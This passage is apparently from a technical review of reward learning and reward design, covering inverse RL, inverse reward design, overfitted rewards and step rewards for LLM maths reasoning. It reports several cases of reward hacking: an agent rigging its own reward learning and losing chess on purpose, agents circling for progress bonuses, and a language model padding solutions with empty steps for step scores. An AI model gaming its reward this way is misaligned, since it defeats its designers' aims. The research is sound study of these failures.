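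Fu and colleagues address this by making the learned reward depend only on the current state. Reward A has that form, but reward B doesn't, since it depends on where the watchman goes next. They trained expert agents on a known reward, hid the reward and tried to recover it from the experts' behaviour. In one test, they moved a wall in a maze after the reward had been learned. Only their method with a state-only reward consistently got the agent to the goal, while the versions that also used actions pushed it along the old, blocked route. In another test, they disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant". With the state-only reward, the ant learned to turn round and crawl, and scored 130.3. An ant trained on the true reward scored 315.5, and a policy copied from the healthy ant scored −58.8.

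Their guarantee assumes that the true reward also depends only on the state. Someone has to judge that the task concerns where the agent is and not what it does there. That judgment would be wrong for a job such as handling glass gently.

More observations can help narrow down the reward. If the watchman takes the back door when the front one is locked, the observer can rule out a reward for using the front door. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) builds on this idea with a learner that creates different environments for the agent it is studying. Economists who infer people's preferences from their choices often add a constraint that selects a single reward from all those that fit, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains, and the analyst chooses that constraint.

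Lazzati and Metelli (2025) write in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward that fits the data and treat it as the true one. They propose instead choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss, and calculating that loss before anyone uses the system. If the loss is too large, the engineers need more data or have to accept a weaker guarantee.

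### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse reward design*, the method of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, uses a designer's written reward as its data. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the settings they have in mind:

P(written reward | true aim) ∝ e^(β × true return in those settings)

The number β states how reliable the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible aim.

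Suppose a designer tests a garden robot in a yard with a dirt path and a lawn. If she writes a penalty for grass, the robot takes the path, and if she doesn't, it crosses the lawn. She may have one of three aims, all equally likely at first:

| Aim | Path | Lawn | Chance of writing the penalty (β = 1) | Probability once she has written it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare the grass only | 3 | 1 | 0.88 | 47% |
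| Spare grass and flowers | 3 | 1 | 0.88 | 47% |
| Speed only | 1 | 3 | 0.12 | 6% |

The chance of 0.88 is e³/(e³ + e¹). Her penalty is strong evidence that she cares about grass, but it leaves the first two aims equally likely, because the yard had no flowers.

The robot then moves to a garden with a flower bed. Crossing the bed scores 10 if flowers don't matter and −2 if they do, while going round it scores 3. With a 0.53 probability that flowers don't matter, crossing scores about 0.53 × 10 − 0.47 × 2 = 4.4 on average, so a robot that maximises the expected reward would cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot judge each route by its lowest score under any plausible aim, so it goes round.

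The method was tested in a grid world where the designer had trained a robot on dirt and grass without considering lava. Lava covered 5% of the test maps. A robot using the method entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and received only raw sensor readings. The method worked less well when the reward relied on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

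In a variation, two sensors agreed about the target during training but disagreed about some squares in the test. The written reward used one sensor, but the other would have worked equally well in training. The robot therefore went to a target that both sensors agreed on.

The cautious robot also avoids new things that are good, such as a large pot of gold. The method works only if the list of possible aims includes something close to the true one, so someone has to think of flowers, or at least of a feature that distinguishes them. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the designer's work easier by letting them write a separate reward for each environment. The program then infers one aim from all the rewards.

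### Learning the reward while acting

So far the learner has had no influence on the data. An agent that learns its reward while pursuing it can have such influence, as *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows with the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The answer of the first parent asked determines the child's reward. If the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor", the child can choose its own reward by choosing whom to ask. It does best by asking the mother, because becoming a banker earns 10 under the banker reward, while becoming a doctor earns 1 under the doctor reward.

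Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *unriggable* if the agent's actions cannot change the reward function it expects to end up with, averaged over the possible answers. A process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world fix the probability of each reward and the agent's experience only helps it discover those facts:

P(reward | experience) = the sum over possible worlds of P(reward | world) × P(world | experience)

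If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals a fact about the world, and the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the child has an even chance of each reward whichever parent it asks. But the child can still influence the result, because when the parents disagree, the correct reward depends on which parent the child asks and not only on the world.

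Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. An agent can't expect evidence to shift its beliefs in a particular direction, so whatever it does, the average of P(world | experience) over everything it might experience equals its starting belief. The average reward function therefore doesn't depend on what the agent does either.

The converse holds in a weaker form. If the set of possible worlds is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one that gives the same expected reward function after every experience, and so leads to the same optimal behaviour. In the child's case, one such process uses odd-looking rewards. If both parents would say "banker", the reward is 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward. If they would disagree, it is half the banker reward plus half the doctor reward. When the mother says "banker", these two possibilities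 average out to the banker reward.

Even an unriggable process can go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is supposed to earn 1 if it wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards for white and black. The swap leaves each reward with an even chance, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap and then lose on purpose, because losing is easier than winning.

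Armstrong and colleagues also tested agents in a small grid world with the career rewards and a cost of 0.1 per step. In one version, the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", but until it asked, the learning process gave each career an even chance of being the right one. The agent therefore asked nobody, in effect deciding what its task was, and went straight for the money, expecting 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. It scored −0.1 under the doctor reward, whereas an agent that had accepted the parents' answer would have earned 0.9.

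To stop the agent from rigging what it learns, Armstrong and colleagues define the reward as what the agent would have learned by following a fixed default policy, regardless of what it actually does. In the grid world, the default was to ask the mother, so her answer determined the reward even if the agent never went near her. The experimenters had to pick that default, and asking the father would sometimes have produced a different task. Armstrong and colleagues add that if people can change the learning process while it runs, the agent will almost certainly be able to rig it, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance.

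### What each method assumes about people

Methods that learn from comparisons assume a rule for how people judge clips. Suppose an annotator who has reward A in mind compares a step of guarding with a step of walking to the gate. They will prefer guarding if they judge by the reward within each clip, since guarding earns 1 and walking earns 0. But they will rate the clips equally if they judge by how far each falls short of the best available action, because both show the best action. A program built on the first rule would wrongly infer from this tie that guarding and walking are equally rewarding. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests whether people's judgments can be moved towards the assumed rule, for example by showing them each clip's score.

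Methods that learn from demonstrations assume a model of how people act. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that a very slightly wrong model can lead to a very wrong reward. In a separate paper, they note that psychological research suggests people discount the future *hyperbolically*, meaning that a delay matters more the sooner it occurs. They show that the behaviour of people who discount this way generally does not provide enough information to identify the right policy.

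Inverse reward design also needs a model of the designer's mistakes. The version Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested does not allow for systematic mistakes, such as always forgetting the same kind of hazard.

Watching people in more situations cannot remove the need for assumptions about what they want or how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe behaviour as the product of a reward and a planner, which turns wants into actions. A watchman who stands at a gate may want to be there and plan well. He may also hate being there and plan so badly that he always does the opposite of what would suit him. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length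 of the description. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a program can rule out the second explanation only if someone builds in an assumption of this kind.

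## Reward functions written by trial and error

The methods in the last section infer a reward from data, but in practice most engineers write one down, train an agent, watch what it does and change the numbers. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward function in the past year, and 22 had refined their latest one by trial and error. Only ten had started from a performance objective for the task, and 15 had started from a reward that someone else had written. Seven had caught an agent exploiting a loophole and rewritten the reward to close it.

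A reward function written by trial and error both defines the task and helps one particular algorithm learn it. An engineer who changes a number in the function because training has stalled may also change the task without noticing.

### Hungry Thirsty

To study this, Booth and colleagues used Hungry Thirsty, a version of the food-and-water grid from Singh, Lewis and Barto's 2009 experiment. The agent moves, eats or drinks on each of 200 steps. Walls block some moves, and eating prevents hunger for only one step. As in the original experiment, a thirsty agent can't eat, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 per step, and the task metric counts the steps on which the agent is not hungry.

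A designer fills in four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. One participant in a later experiment, P25, chose these:

| Agent's condition | P25's reward | Task metric |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 | 0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 | 0 |
| Fed but thirsty | −0.35 | 1 |
| Fed and not thirsty | 1 | 1 |

An agent earns the most reward under P25's numbers by standing at the water and drinking forever. The numbers still look reasonable, since the best condition gets the highest reward and the worst gets the lowest.

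Suppose food and water are nine steps apart, the longest distance on a four-by-four grid, and rewards are not discounted. An agent that drinks on every step stays hungry but not thirsty, and earns 0.3 per step. If it walks to the food instead, it has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of getting there without becoming thirsty, in which case it earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 on the way. It then eats ten times, about the average before thirst returns, and earns at most 10. It loses 9 walking back thirsty. The trip takes 28 steps and earns at most 3.7, while 28 steps at the water earn 8.4.

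The trip scores 10 under the task metric, and standing at the water scores 0. P25 meant the 0.3 as a small reward for a useful condition, but the agent can collect it 200 times in an episode without risking the walk.

### One reward, several algorithms

Booth and colleagues also asked whether a reward that works well with one learning algorithm works well with another. They let each of the four numbers take one of nine values between −1 and 1 and removed combinations that obviously favoured endless drinking, which left 5,196 reward functions. For each one, they trained ten Q-learning agents over 2,000 episodes and counted all the steps on which the agents were not hungry. They then repeated this with other discount factors and another learning rate, which controls how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates.

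They compared the resulting rankings using *Kendall's tau*. It is 1 if two rankings put every pair of rewards in the same order, −1 if they put every pair in the opposite order, and 0 if they are unrelated. Tau was 0.07 between the rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8. Leaving ties aside, a reward that beat another at 0.99 had only about a 53.5% chance of beating it at 0.8. Tau for the other pairs of settings was between 0.04 and 0.12.

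One reward function gave 0.1 to an agent that was fed and not thirsty and −1 in every other condition. Over 1,000 further runs, it produced an average of about 94,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 12,600 at 0.99.

Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. The team tested 107 rewards with Q-learning and three methods that use neural networks, and only one of the six pairs of algorithms had a tau above 0.13. One reward scored 232,055 with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C, and 30 more runs confirmed a large gap.

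Booth and colleagues describe such rewards as *overfitted*, meaning that they beat some alternative in the settings where the designer tried them but lose to it across a wider range of settings. Overfitting makes comparisons between algorithms unreliable. If researchers adjust a reward until their own algorithm learns well and then give the same reward to a rival algorithm, the rival is at a disadvantage.

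The scores count meals eaten during training, so a reward that leads to the right behaviour slowly gets a low score. The rankings therefore reflect how much a reward speeds up learning more than whether it specifies the task correctly. For two of the neural-network methods, the best of the 107 rewards was the task metric itself.

### Thirty experts

For the next experiment, the team recruited 30 people with research experience or advanced coursework in reinforcement learning, more than half of them doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty. The ten whose agents ate the most would earn a bonus. While an agent trained, the screen plotted the task metric beside the participant's own reward. The first 12 people struggled with a six-by-six grid, so the other 18 got a four-by-four one.

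Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it ate as much as the best policy for the task metric. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 (53%) failed to encode the task in at least one layout. The layout changed at random each time a participant trained a new agent, so someone who saw only short routes would have had little reason to suspect a problem. The result supports the premise of inverse reward design, that a written reward is evidence about the designer's aim in the situations the designer had in mind.

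To measure overfitting, the team looked at 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts. They retrained agents on all of those rewards with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a reward the participant had discarded beat the submitted one by at least 20,000 steps without hunger with at least one algorithm. P20, for example, abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

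The 68% is weaker evidence than the 53%. Participants were asked for the best combination of reward and algorithm, so they had no reason to choose a reward that suited other algorithms. The test also didn't account for the algorithm each person had picked. It shows that the rewards transferred badly, but P20's choice may have been sensible for P20's own agent.

The participants had also talked through their decisions, and in the transcripts 83% of them set the rewards by judging how good it was to be in each condition, as P25 did. But the algorithm adds up the rewards over an episode and tries to maximize the total, so how often the agent can collect a reward matters as much as its size. Only about 30% of participants mentioned this. One of them, P23, warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty could keep the agent at the water. Yet P23's own submission gave 0.5 for that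 condition, and when food and water were in opposite corners, the best policy under it was to stay at the water.

In this task, every available algorithm could learn from the task metric alone, but 97% of participants still added a signal to help the agent learn. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to specify the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm that engineers may adjust freely. The first definition stays fixed, so anyone can check a trained agent against it.

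### Cars that would rather crash than park

Published research has similar faults. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, reviewed 19 papers that trained simulated cars by reinforcement learning, and studied ten of them closely. They devised eight simple checks for reward functions, most of which a designer can run without training an agent. Failing any of the first five indicates an error in the reward, and failing any of the last three is a warning.

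| What the check looks for | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|
| Shaping without a safety guarantee | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping; none of the 8 studied closely discussed a guarantee |
| Preferences that people would reject | 7 of 9 rewards preferred a crash to staying parked |
| Too much tolerance of risk | All 9 |
| Loopholes an agent can learn | One paper reported a car that kept to the middle of a racetrack at the cost of speed |
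| Missing outcomes | All 10 |
| The same outcome counted twice | No count given |
| Design by trial and error | All 8 whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description of the problem | 9 of 10 |

The second check needs only arithmetic. One of the rewards comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It pays 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of added speed. It deducts 2 if the car leaves its lane completely, and 0.00002 times the collision damage. Knox and colleagues applied it to a one-kilometre route on which the car reaches 60 km/h, and set the damage at 1 for a total loss:

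- Crashing halfway earns 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002, or about 501.
- Staying parked earns 0.
- Arriving safely earns 1,000 + 3 = 1,003.

Most people would leave the car parked if the alternative were a certain crash, but this reward ranks the crash 501 points higher.

Raising the collision penalty to 600 would reverse that order, since the crash would then total −99. But a car that crashed on nine trips out of ten would still average 0.1 × 1,003 − 0.9 × 99, or about 11 per trip, which beats the parked car. To detect this kind of error, the third check calculates the crash rate at which driving and staying parked are worth the same. For the most cautious of the nine rewards, that rate was one collision per 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States crash about 2,000 times less often than that.

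These figures don't show that the trained cars drove this badly. One of the seven rewards that favoured a crash was for a racing game, where real-world safety hardly matters. Most of the papers that used shaping also judged their cars by measures other than total reward. Those measures kept the flaw out of the main results but made it hard to tell whether a collision came from poor learning or from a reward that favoured it.

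Knox and colleagues accept that a realistic collision penalty can teach a beginner to stay parked, because early in training nearly every drive ends in a crash. They propose writing the true penalty into the task reward and adding a temporary shaping reward that softens it at first and disappears as the car improves. They do not object to adjusting this shaping reward by trial and error, or to changing the task reward if an agent's behaviour has taught the designer something new about what the task should be. A change made only because the agent is learning slowly belongs in the shaping reward.

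### Testing a reward before training

Training an agent to test each new version of a reward is slow. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) propose comparing the reward with a person's preferences instead. An expert picks the better episode in each of several recorded pairs, and a program calculates which one earns the higher return. The *trajectory alignment coefficient* measures how well these rankings agree, using Kendall's tau. If they match on 12 of 15 pairs and differ on three, with no ties, the score is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. Potential-based shaping does not affect the score if the episodes run indefinitely and start in the same way, so a designer can add that kind of help without it registering as a change to the task.

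In a test where 11 practitioners chose between finished reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, the score raised their success at picking good ones by 41%. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave another 11 practitioners the harder job of setting eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Agents trained on the rewards of the six people who saw the score landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the five who did not. With so few people, the size of the benefit is uncertain. The work remained slow, taking an average of 44 adjustments with the score and 50 without it.

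The method relies on the expert to define good behaviour. In the lander study, one of the researchers acted as the expert and compared 148 pairs of video clips. The weights could express the expert's preferences only if the reward's eight features covered everything the expert cared about, and the researchers assumed they did.

### Language models as reward designers

Language models can now do much of the trial and error. In Eureka (Ma and colleagues, 2023), a language model writes several reward functions as code, and the system trains an agent on each. The model then reads statistics on each part of the reward and uses them to revise the functions. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used a similar search to produce racing agents about as good as those trained on expert-designed rewards.

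People still supply the standard the search uses to compare versions. The system in *RDA* (2026) also lets a model watch the agent's behaviour, but the prompt used for the Eureka comparison contains the code that defines success. Human judgments could replace such a standard, but *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* points out that the work grows with the number of candidate rewards, which defeats much of the purpose of automating the search. Bahrpeyma warns that the ability to write and revise reward code does not guarantee a reward that preserves the task or resists exploitation.

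*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines how rewards written by language models go wrong. In one task, an agent on an eight-by-eight grid has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, wrote a reward function that gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles to collect this reward and finished the task only about 5% of the time, much as Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle had circled for its progress bonus. In other cases, the model misunderstood the environment's code, for example by confusing the numbers for different actions.

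The system checks for the first kind of failure by comparing the reward with the task metric. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20% after a trial run of 500 episodes, the system sends the model a warning about a possible loophole and prompts it for a new version. After up to three rounds, the average success rate was 97.6%, compared with 58.3% for rewards the model wrote in one attempt and 2.3% with no shaping.

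Much of that improvement came from telling the model about common mistakes. Success was still 87.6% when Wang and colleagues removed the specific warnings but kept the general list of mistakes, and it fell to 68.6% when they removed the list too. Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, was given the list and a full description of the environment from the start. It reached 91.1% in one attempt and 99.9% after revision, but the difference is too uncertain to credit to the revisions. None of the rewards in this comparison misused the environment's code, so such errors seem to have come largely from incomplete instructions.

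The diagnosis fails when nobody has defined success. Wang and colleagues also tested the system on two simulated robots that had to run or hop forward. These tasks have no end point, so the program recorded a success rate of 0 even when the robot was doing well. With rewards of around 2,000 and a recorded success rate of 0, the loophole warning appeared in every round, and the model responded by deleting useful parts of the reward. On the hopping task, the revised rewards produced an average return of 525, while the simulator's standard reward reached 882 with the same amount of training. Watching for falling or stagnant returns stopped the false warnings but did not clearly improve the results.

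### Models that judge progress

A model can also supply a potential instead of a reward, which limits the harm its mistakes can do. The vision models that Müller and Kudenko used to compare images of robot arms were often wrong. Their accuracy ranged from 48% to 75% across seven tasks, while always choosing the image in the same position would have scored 49.5%. One of the two models was given four of the tasks, and on each it preferred the second image at least 80% of the time, even though it saw every pair in both orders.

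When the model's scores served directly as an extra reward, these errors kept the robot from learning well on three of the five main tasks. The same kind of scores sped up learning on all five when used as potentials. The robot still learned to open a door when the researchers deliberately made every label wrong. People had to provide the reward for success and a description of the goal. They also had to correct some descriptions, for example to say which stove burner the robot should use.

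In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to language models that carry out household tasks and science experiments in simulated worlds. Given two partly finished attempts at the same task, existing models picked the one that was further along 92.5% of the time, but they placed an attempt correctly on a list of milestones 74.7% of the time. Zhao and colleagues turned the milestones into potentials between 0 and 1 and added the changes in potential to the reward for finishing the task. In every configuration they compared, this raised success rates above those from training on the final outcome alone.

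Their method loses the guarantee of the shaping theorem because it can discount later rewards more steeply than the shaping formula does. For example, two attempts might both finish in three steps, the first passing through potentials of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the second through 0, 0, 0.5 and 1. If the formula uses no discount, the shaping rewards are 0.5, 0 and 0.5 for the first attempt and 0, 0.5 and 0.5 for the second, and both sets add up to 1. If training then halves the value of rewards with each step, the totals become 0.625 and 0.375. The agent earns more for making progress early, even though both attempts finish at the same time.

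A success check built into each simulated world determines what counts as finishing the task. The model assesses only progress, and the milestones come from a written task description and one successful expert attempt.

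## Step rewards for mathematical reasoning

A language model solving a maths problem usually writes out its reasoning in steps before answering. An *outcome reward* depends only on whether the final answer is right, while a *process reward* scores the steps. When researchers combined the two in training, they generally treated getting the right answer as the task and added the step scores to help.

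Step rewards help because the outcome reward comes so late. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines the outcome reward as zero on every token (a word or part of a word) except the last. If the model makes a mistake in line 7 of a 12-line solution, training makes all 12 lines less likely, including the six correct lines before the mistake. A score for each step can show where the solution went wrong.

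At first, people labeled the steps by hand, and Lightman and colleagues trained a scoring model on such labels in 2023. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) reports that models trained to score steps consistently outperform those that score only whole solutions on reasoning tasks. Hand labeling is expensive, so a later system, Math-Shepherd, automated it. A language model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's label depends on how often the model reaches the right answer.

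These two kinds of label measure different things. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes whether a step is correct from how much it is expected to contribute to the final answer. The automatic method may give a good label to a line such as "let us begin", which contributes nothing, because a solution can still succeed after it.

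### A solution worth 146.42

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether step scores improve training when an exact check of the answer is already available (*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*). They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on questions from MathInstruct and tested it on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. To label each step, they had a larger model write eight continuations from it and counted the step as correct if any continuation reached the right answer. A scoring model trained on these labels then scored each new step between 0 and 1.

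Apart from a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the total reward for a solution with K steps was:

5 × (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) + score₁ + score₂ + … + score_K

One question asked for the tenth term of 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, … The model wrote five steps that looked like ordinary reasoning and scored between 0.93 and 0.98. It then added steps of just one word, such as "ready" or "nothing", or an emoji. The examples Gao and colleagues show scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but every one added to the total, which reached 146.42. The first five steps and a right answer would have earned 9.78. Since no step can score above 1, the solution must have had more than 140 steps.

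The padding increased the reward for the same reason as the bicycle's circles. The designers could see the damage in the share of MATH problems the model solved, which was 24.90% before training and 30.58% after training on the success reward alone. With the step scores added, the share was 11.16% after the first of five passes through the training questions, and it fell further in later passes.

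Gao and colleagues also tried a learned model that scored whole solutions. Adding it to the success reward gave 30.57%, almost exactly the same as the success reward alone. They suggest that a learned estimate of whether the answer is right adds nothing when the training program can check the answer directly.

Liu and colleagues conclude that step scores often work better than whole-solution scores for choosing among several solutions, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear. One likely reason is that ranking a model's solutions doesn't train the model to get high scores. During reinforcement learning, the model writes many thousands of solutions and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scores well.

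### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs. Write qₖ for the score of step k. *Clip* subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with 0:

reward for step k = min(qₖ − η, 0)

*Delta* subtracts the next step's score from the current one. The last step gets nothing because the success reward already covers it:

- steps 1 to K − 2: qₖ − qₖ₊₁
- step K − 1: qₖ
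- step K: 0

The table applies both to an invented four-step solution, with η = 0.7. The last column shows exact potential-based shaping without discounting, using each score as the potential of the solution so far. The potential is 0.5 for the question alone and 0 for the finished solution.

| Step | Score | Clip | Delta | Exact shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
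| 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 4 (answer) | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Total | 3.0 | −0.1 | 0.9 | −0.5 |

Under Clip, an extra step can never raise the total, and an empty step that scores 0.15 lowers it by 0.55. But the penalties in a long solution can now outweigh the reward for a right answer. Sixty steps that each score 0.1 below the threshold lower the total by 6, while a right answer adds only 5. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another formula with similar effects, in which the reward for each step is the logarithm of its estimated probability of being correct. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so a step scored at 0.98 lowers the total by 0.02 and one scored at 0.12 lowers it by 2.12.

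Delta stops padding because the scores cancel:

(q₁ − q₂) + (q₂ − q₃) + … + (q_{K−2} − q_{K−1}) + q_{K−1} = q₁

However many steps the model adds, the total stays at the score of the first one.

### What Delta leaves behind

Exact shaping also makes the scores cancel, but its total is minus the potential of the question (−0.5 in the table), which is fixed before the model writes anything. Delta leaves the score of the first step, which the model writes.

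Suppose a model can open a solution in two ways. A conventional opening scores 0.9 and leads to a right answer 40% of the time, while an unusual one scores 0.5 and succeeds 45% of the time. If a right answer earns 5, the conventional opening earns 0.9 + 2 = 2.9 on average and the unusual one 0.5 + 2.25 = 2.75. The total reward therefore favors the opening that solves fewer problems. The harm is limited because first-step scores can differ by at most 1, which can outweigh a gap of at most 20 percentage points in the success rate.

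The learning algorithm credits each step with the rewards from that step onwards, so comparing totals is not enough. Gao and colleagues prove that under Delta these rewards add up to the step's own score plus the success reward. In the table, the rewards from step 2 onwards add up to −0.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 0.6, which is the score of step 2. Under exact shaping, they add up to −0.3 + 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.9. This is minus the score of step 1, which the model can no longer change when it writes step 2.

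So Delta still rewards each step for its own score, but not for the scores of later steps. This caps the reward, as Gao and colleagues intended, but it does not turn the step scores into the kind of reward that the shaping theorem guarantees will leave the optimal policy unchanged.

On the small model, Clip alone reached 30.30%, Delta alone 30.68% and the two together 31.44%. The team then compared the success reward alone with the success reward plus both repairs on six models, always taking the likeliest next token when they tested them:

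| Model | Before training | Success reward alone | With repaired step scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 24.90% | 30.58% | 31.44% |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 69.98% | 70.26% | 70.94% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 76.00% | 76.34% | 76.78% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 57.54% | 60.14% | 60.54% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct | 75.30% | 76.42% | 76.00% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.30% | 83.16% | 83.38% |

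The step scores helped five models and hurt one, and the largest gain, 0.86 points, is 43 of the 5,000 test problems. Differences this small could easily arise by chance in a single training run. The evidence is somewhat better when words are sampled at random according to the models' probabilities, because all six models then scored 0.4 to 1.8 points higher with the step scores.

### Proofs that a computer can check

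By 2026, several groups were describing such rewards as potentials, and some claimed the theorem's guarantee. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) presents a proof of "optimal policy invariance" for a score of a model's reasoning. The paper gives the question alone a potential of 0, so the shaping rewards add up to the score of the finished response. The theorem requires the final potential to be zero, so its guarantee fails here, as it did for the robot near the stairwell.

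*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) makes a more modest claim and uses a more reliable scorer. Lean is a program that checks formal proofs. Each proof is a series of commands, called tactics, and Lean reports which ones fail. If the whole proof passes, every tactic gets 1. If the proof fails, the tactics before the first error get −0.05, and those from the error onward get −0.1. Kim and Yun combine these scores with a reward for completing the proof.

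They tested the prover STP-Lean on MiniF2F, a set of formal competition problems, with 64 attempts at each problem. It solved 56.7% before the extra training, 57.9% after training on complete proofs alone, 56.8% after training on tactic scores alone, and 59.2% after training on both. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate-level problems, training on both gave no gain with 64 attempts (19.0%, against 19.1% before training), but it did with 32.

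Kim and Yun write that the ideal potential would be the probability that the proof so far can be completed. It would rise with each sound tactic and drop to zero at the first error. Nobody knows that probability, so they use the tactic scores as a rough stand-in. They set the potential at the end of a finished attempt to 0 and choose the earlier potentials so that the differences match the scores.

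That can be done for any list of rewards, including the bicycle's bonus. A successful proof with ten tactics would give the starting theorem a potential of −10, and one with five tactics would give the same theorem −5, but a true potential function assigns each state one number, however the attempt turns out. Kim and Yun say they offer the comparison to explain their design and do not claim a formal guarantee.

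A scorer that always judges validity correctly can still miss a lack of progress. On a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, the trained model substituted nine pairs of small numbers into an equation and then called a tactic for simple integer arithmetic, which could not handle the problem. Lean accepted the substitutions, although they did not advance the proof, so only the final call received the error penalty.

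### Tools, predictions and length

In *TACO*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model that answers questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge part of one. During training, a program makes the model give a short answer just before it uses the tool and another after it has considered the result. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0. This score serves as the potential, and the reward is the second answer's score minus the first's. A crop that turns a wrong answer into a right one earns 2, and a crop that leaves the score unchanged earns 0.

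The team also tried adding the two numbers instead of subtracting them. The model then learned to write its answer early, so that both short answers copied it. Its accuracy during training rose fastest at first but ended below that of a model trained on final answers alone. Across five benchmarks it averaged 67.5%, compared with 72.0% for the version that used the difference.

Feng and colleagues cite the shaping theorem but call it a "soundness argument", not a guarantee. The short answers only approximate how promising the reasoning is, and the training method, a variant of GRPO, rescales the rewards within each group of attempts. The summed reward could also encourage a model to hold back its answer, because a model that is wrong before the crop and right after it earns 2, while one that is right throughout earns 0. The trained model used its tools less than comparable models did, which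 suggests that it did not exploit this.

The rescaling can give a small shaping reward great influence. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), agents predict what they will observe next, and the accuracy of their predictions serves as the potential. When every attempt in a group fails, all receive the same task reward, so the rescaling magnifies any remaining differences in the shaping reward. Training collapsed into behaviour that was optimal for prediction. The paper notes that the theorem did not apply in any case, because the potential scored the agent's own predictions and so depended on its policy.

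Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, propose a potential based on how many tokens a model still has to write. If n tokens remain, the value to be predicted is −(1 − γⁿ). With γ = 0.99, this is about −0.63 with 100 tokens left, −0.10 with ten left, and 0 at the end. A token that brings the end closer than expected therefore earns a positive shaping reward.

Zhang and colleagues state that the method would preserve the optimum if the potential stayed fixed during training and the task used the same discount factor. But training changes how the model writes, so a frozen predictor's predictions go out of date, which makes it less helpful but not unsafe. If the predictor were updated during training, the standard guarantee would no longer apply. Zhang and colleagues recommend freezing it, but they did no reinforcement learning with it, so the proposal remains untested.

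They contrast the potential with a direct penalty for length, which changes what the model is asked to do. On a 2025 maths competition, a model trained with such a penalty wrote 5,599 tokens per problem, compared with 6,595 for the original model, and its accuracy was 51.25% instead of 60.00%. An engineer who regards short answers as part of the task may accept some loss of accuracy. The potential would not suit that engineer, because it is designed to leave the optimum unchanged.

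### A controller with no help at all

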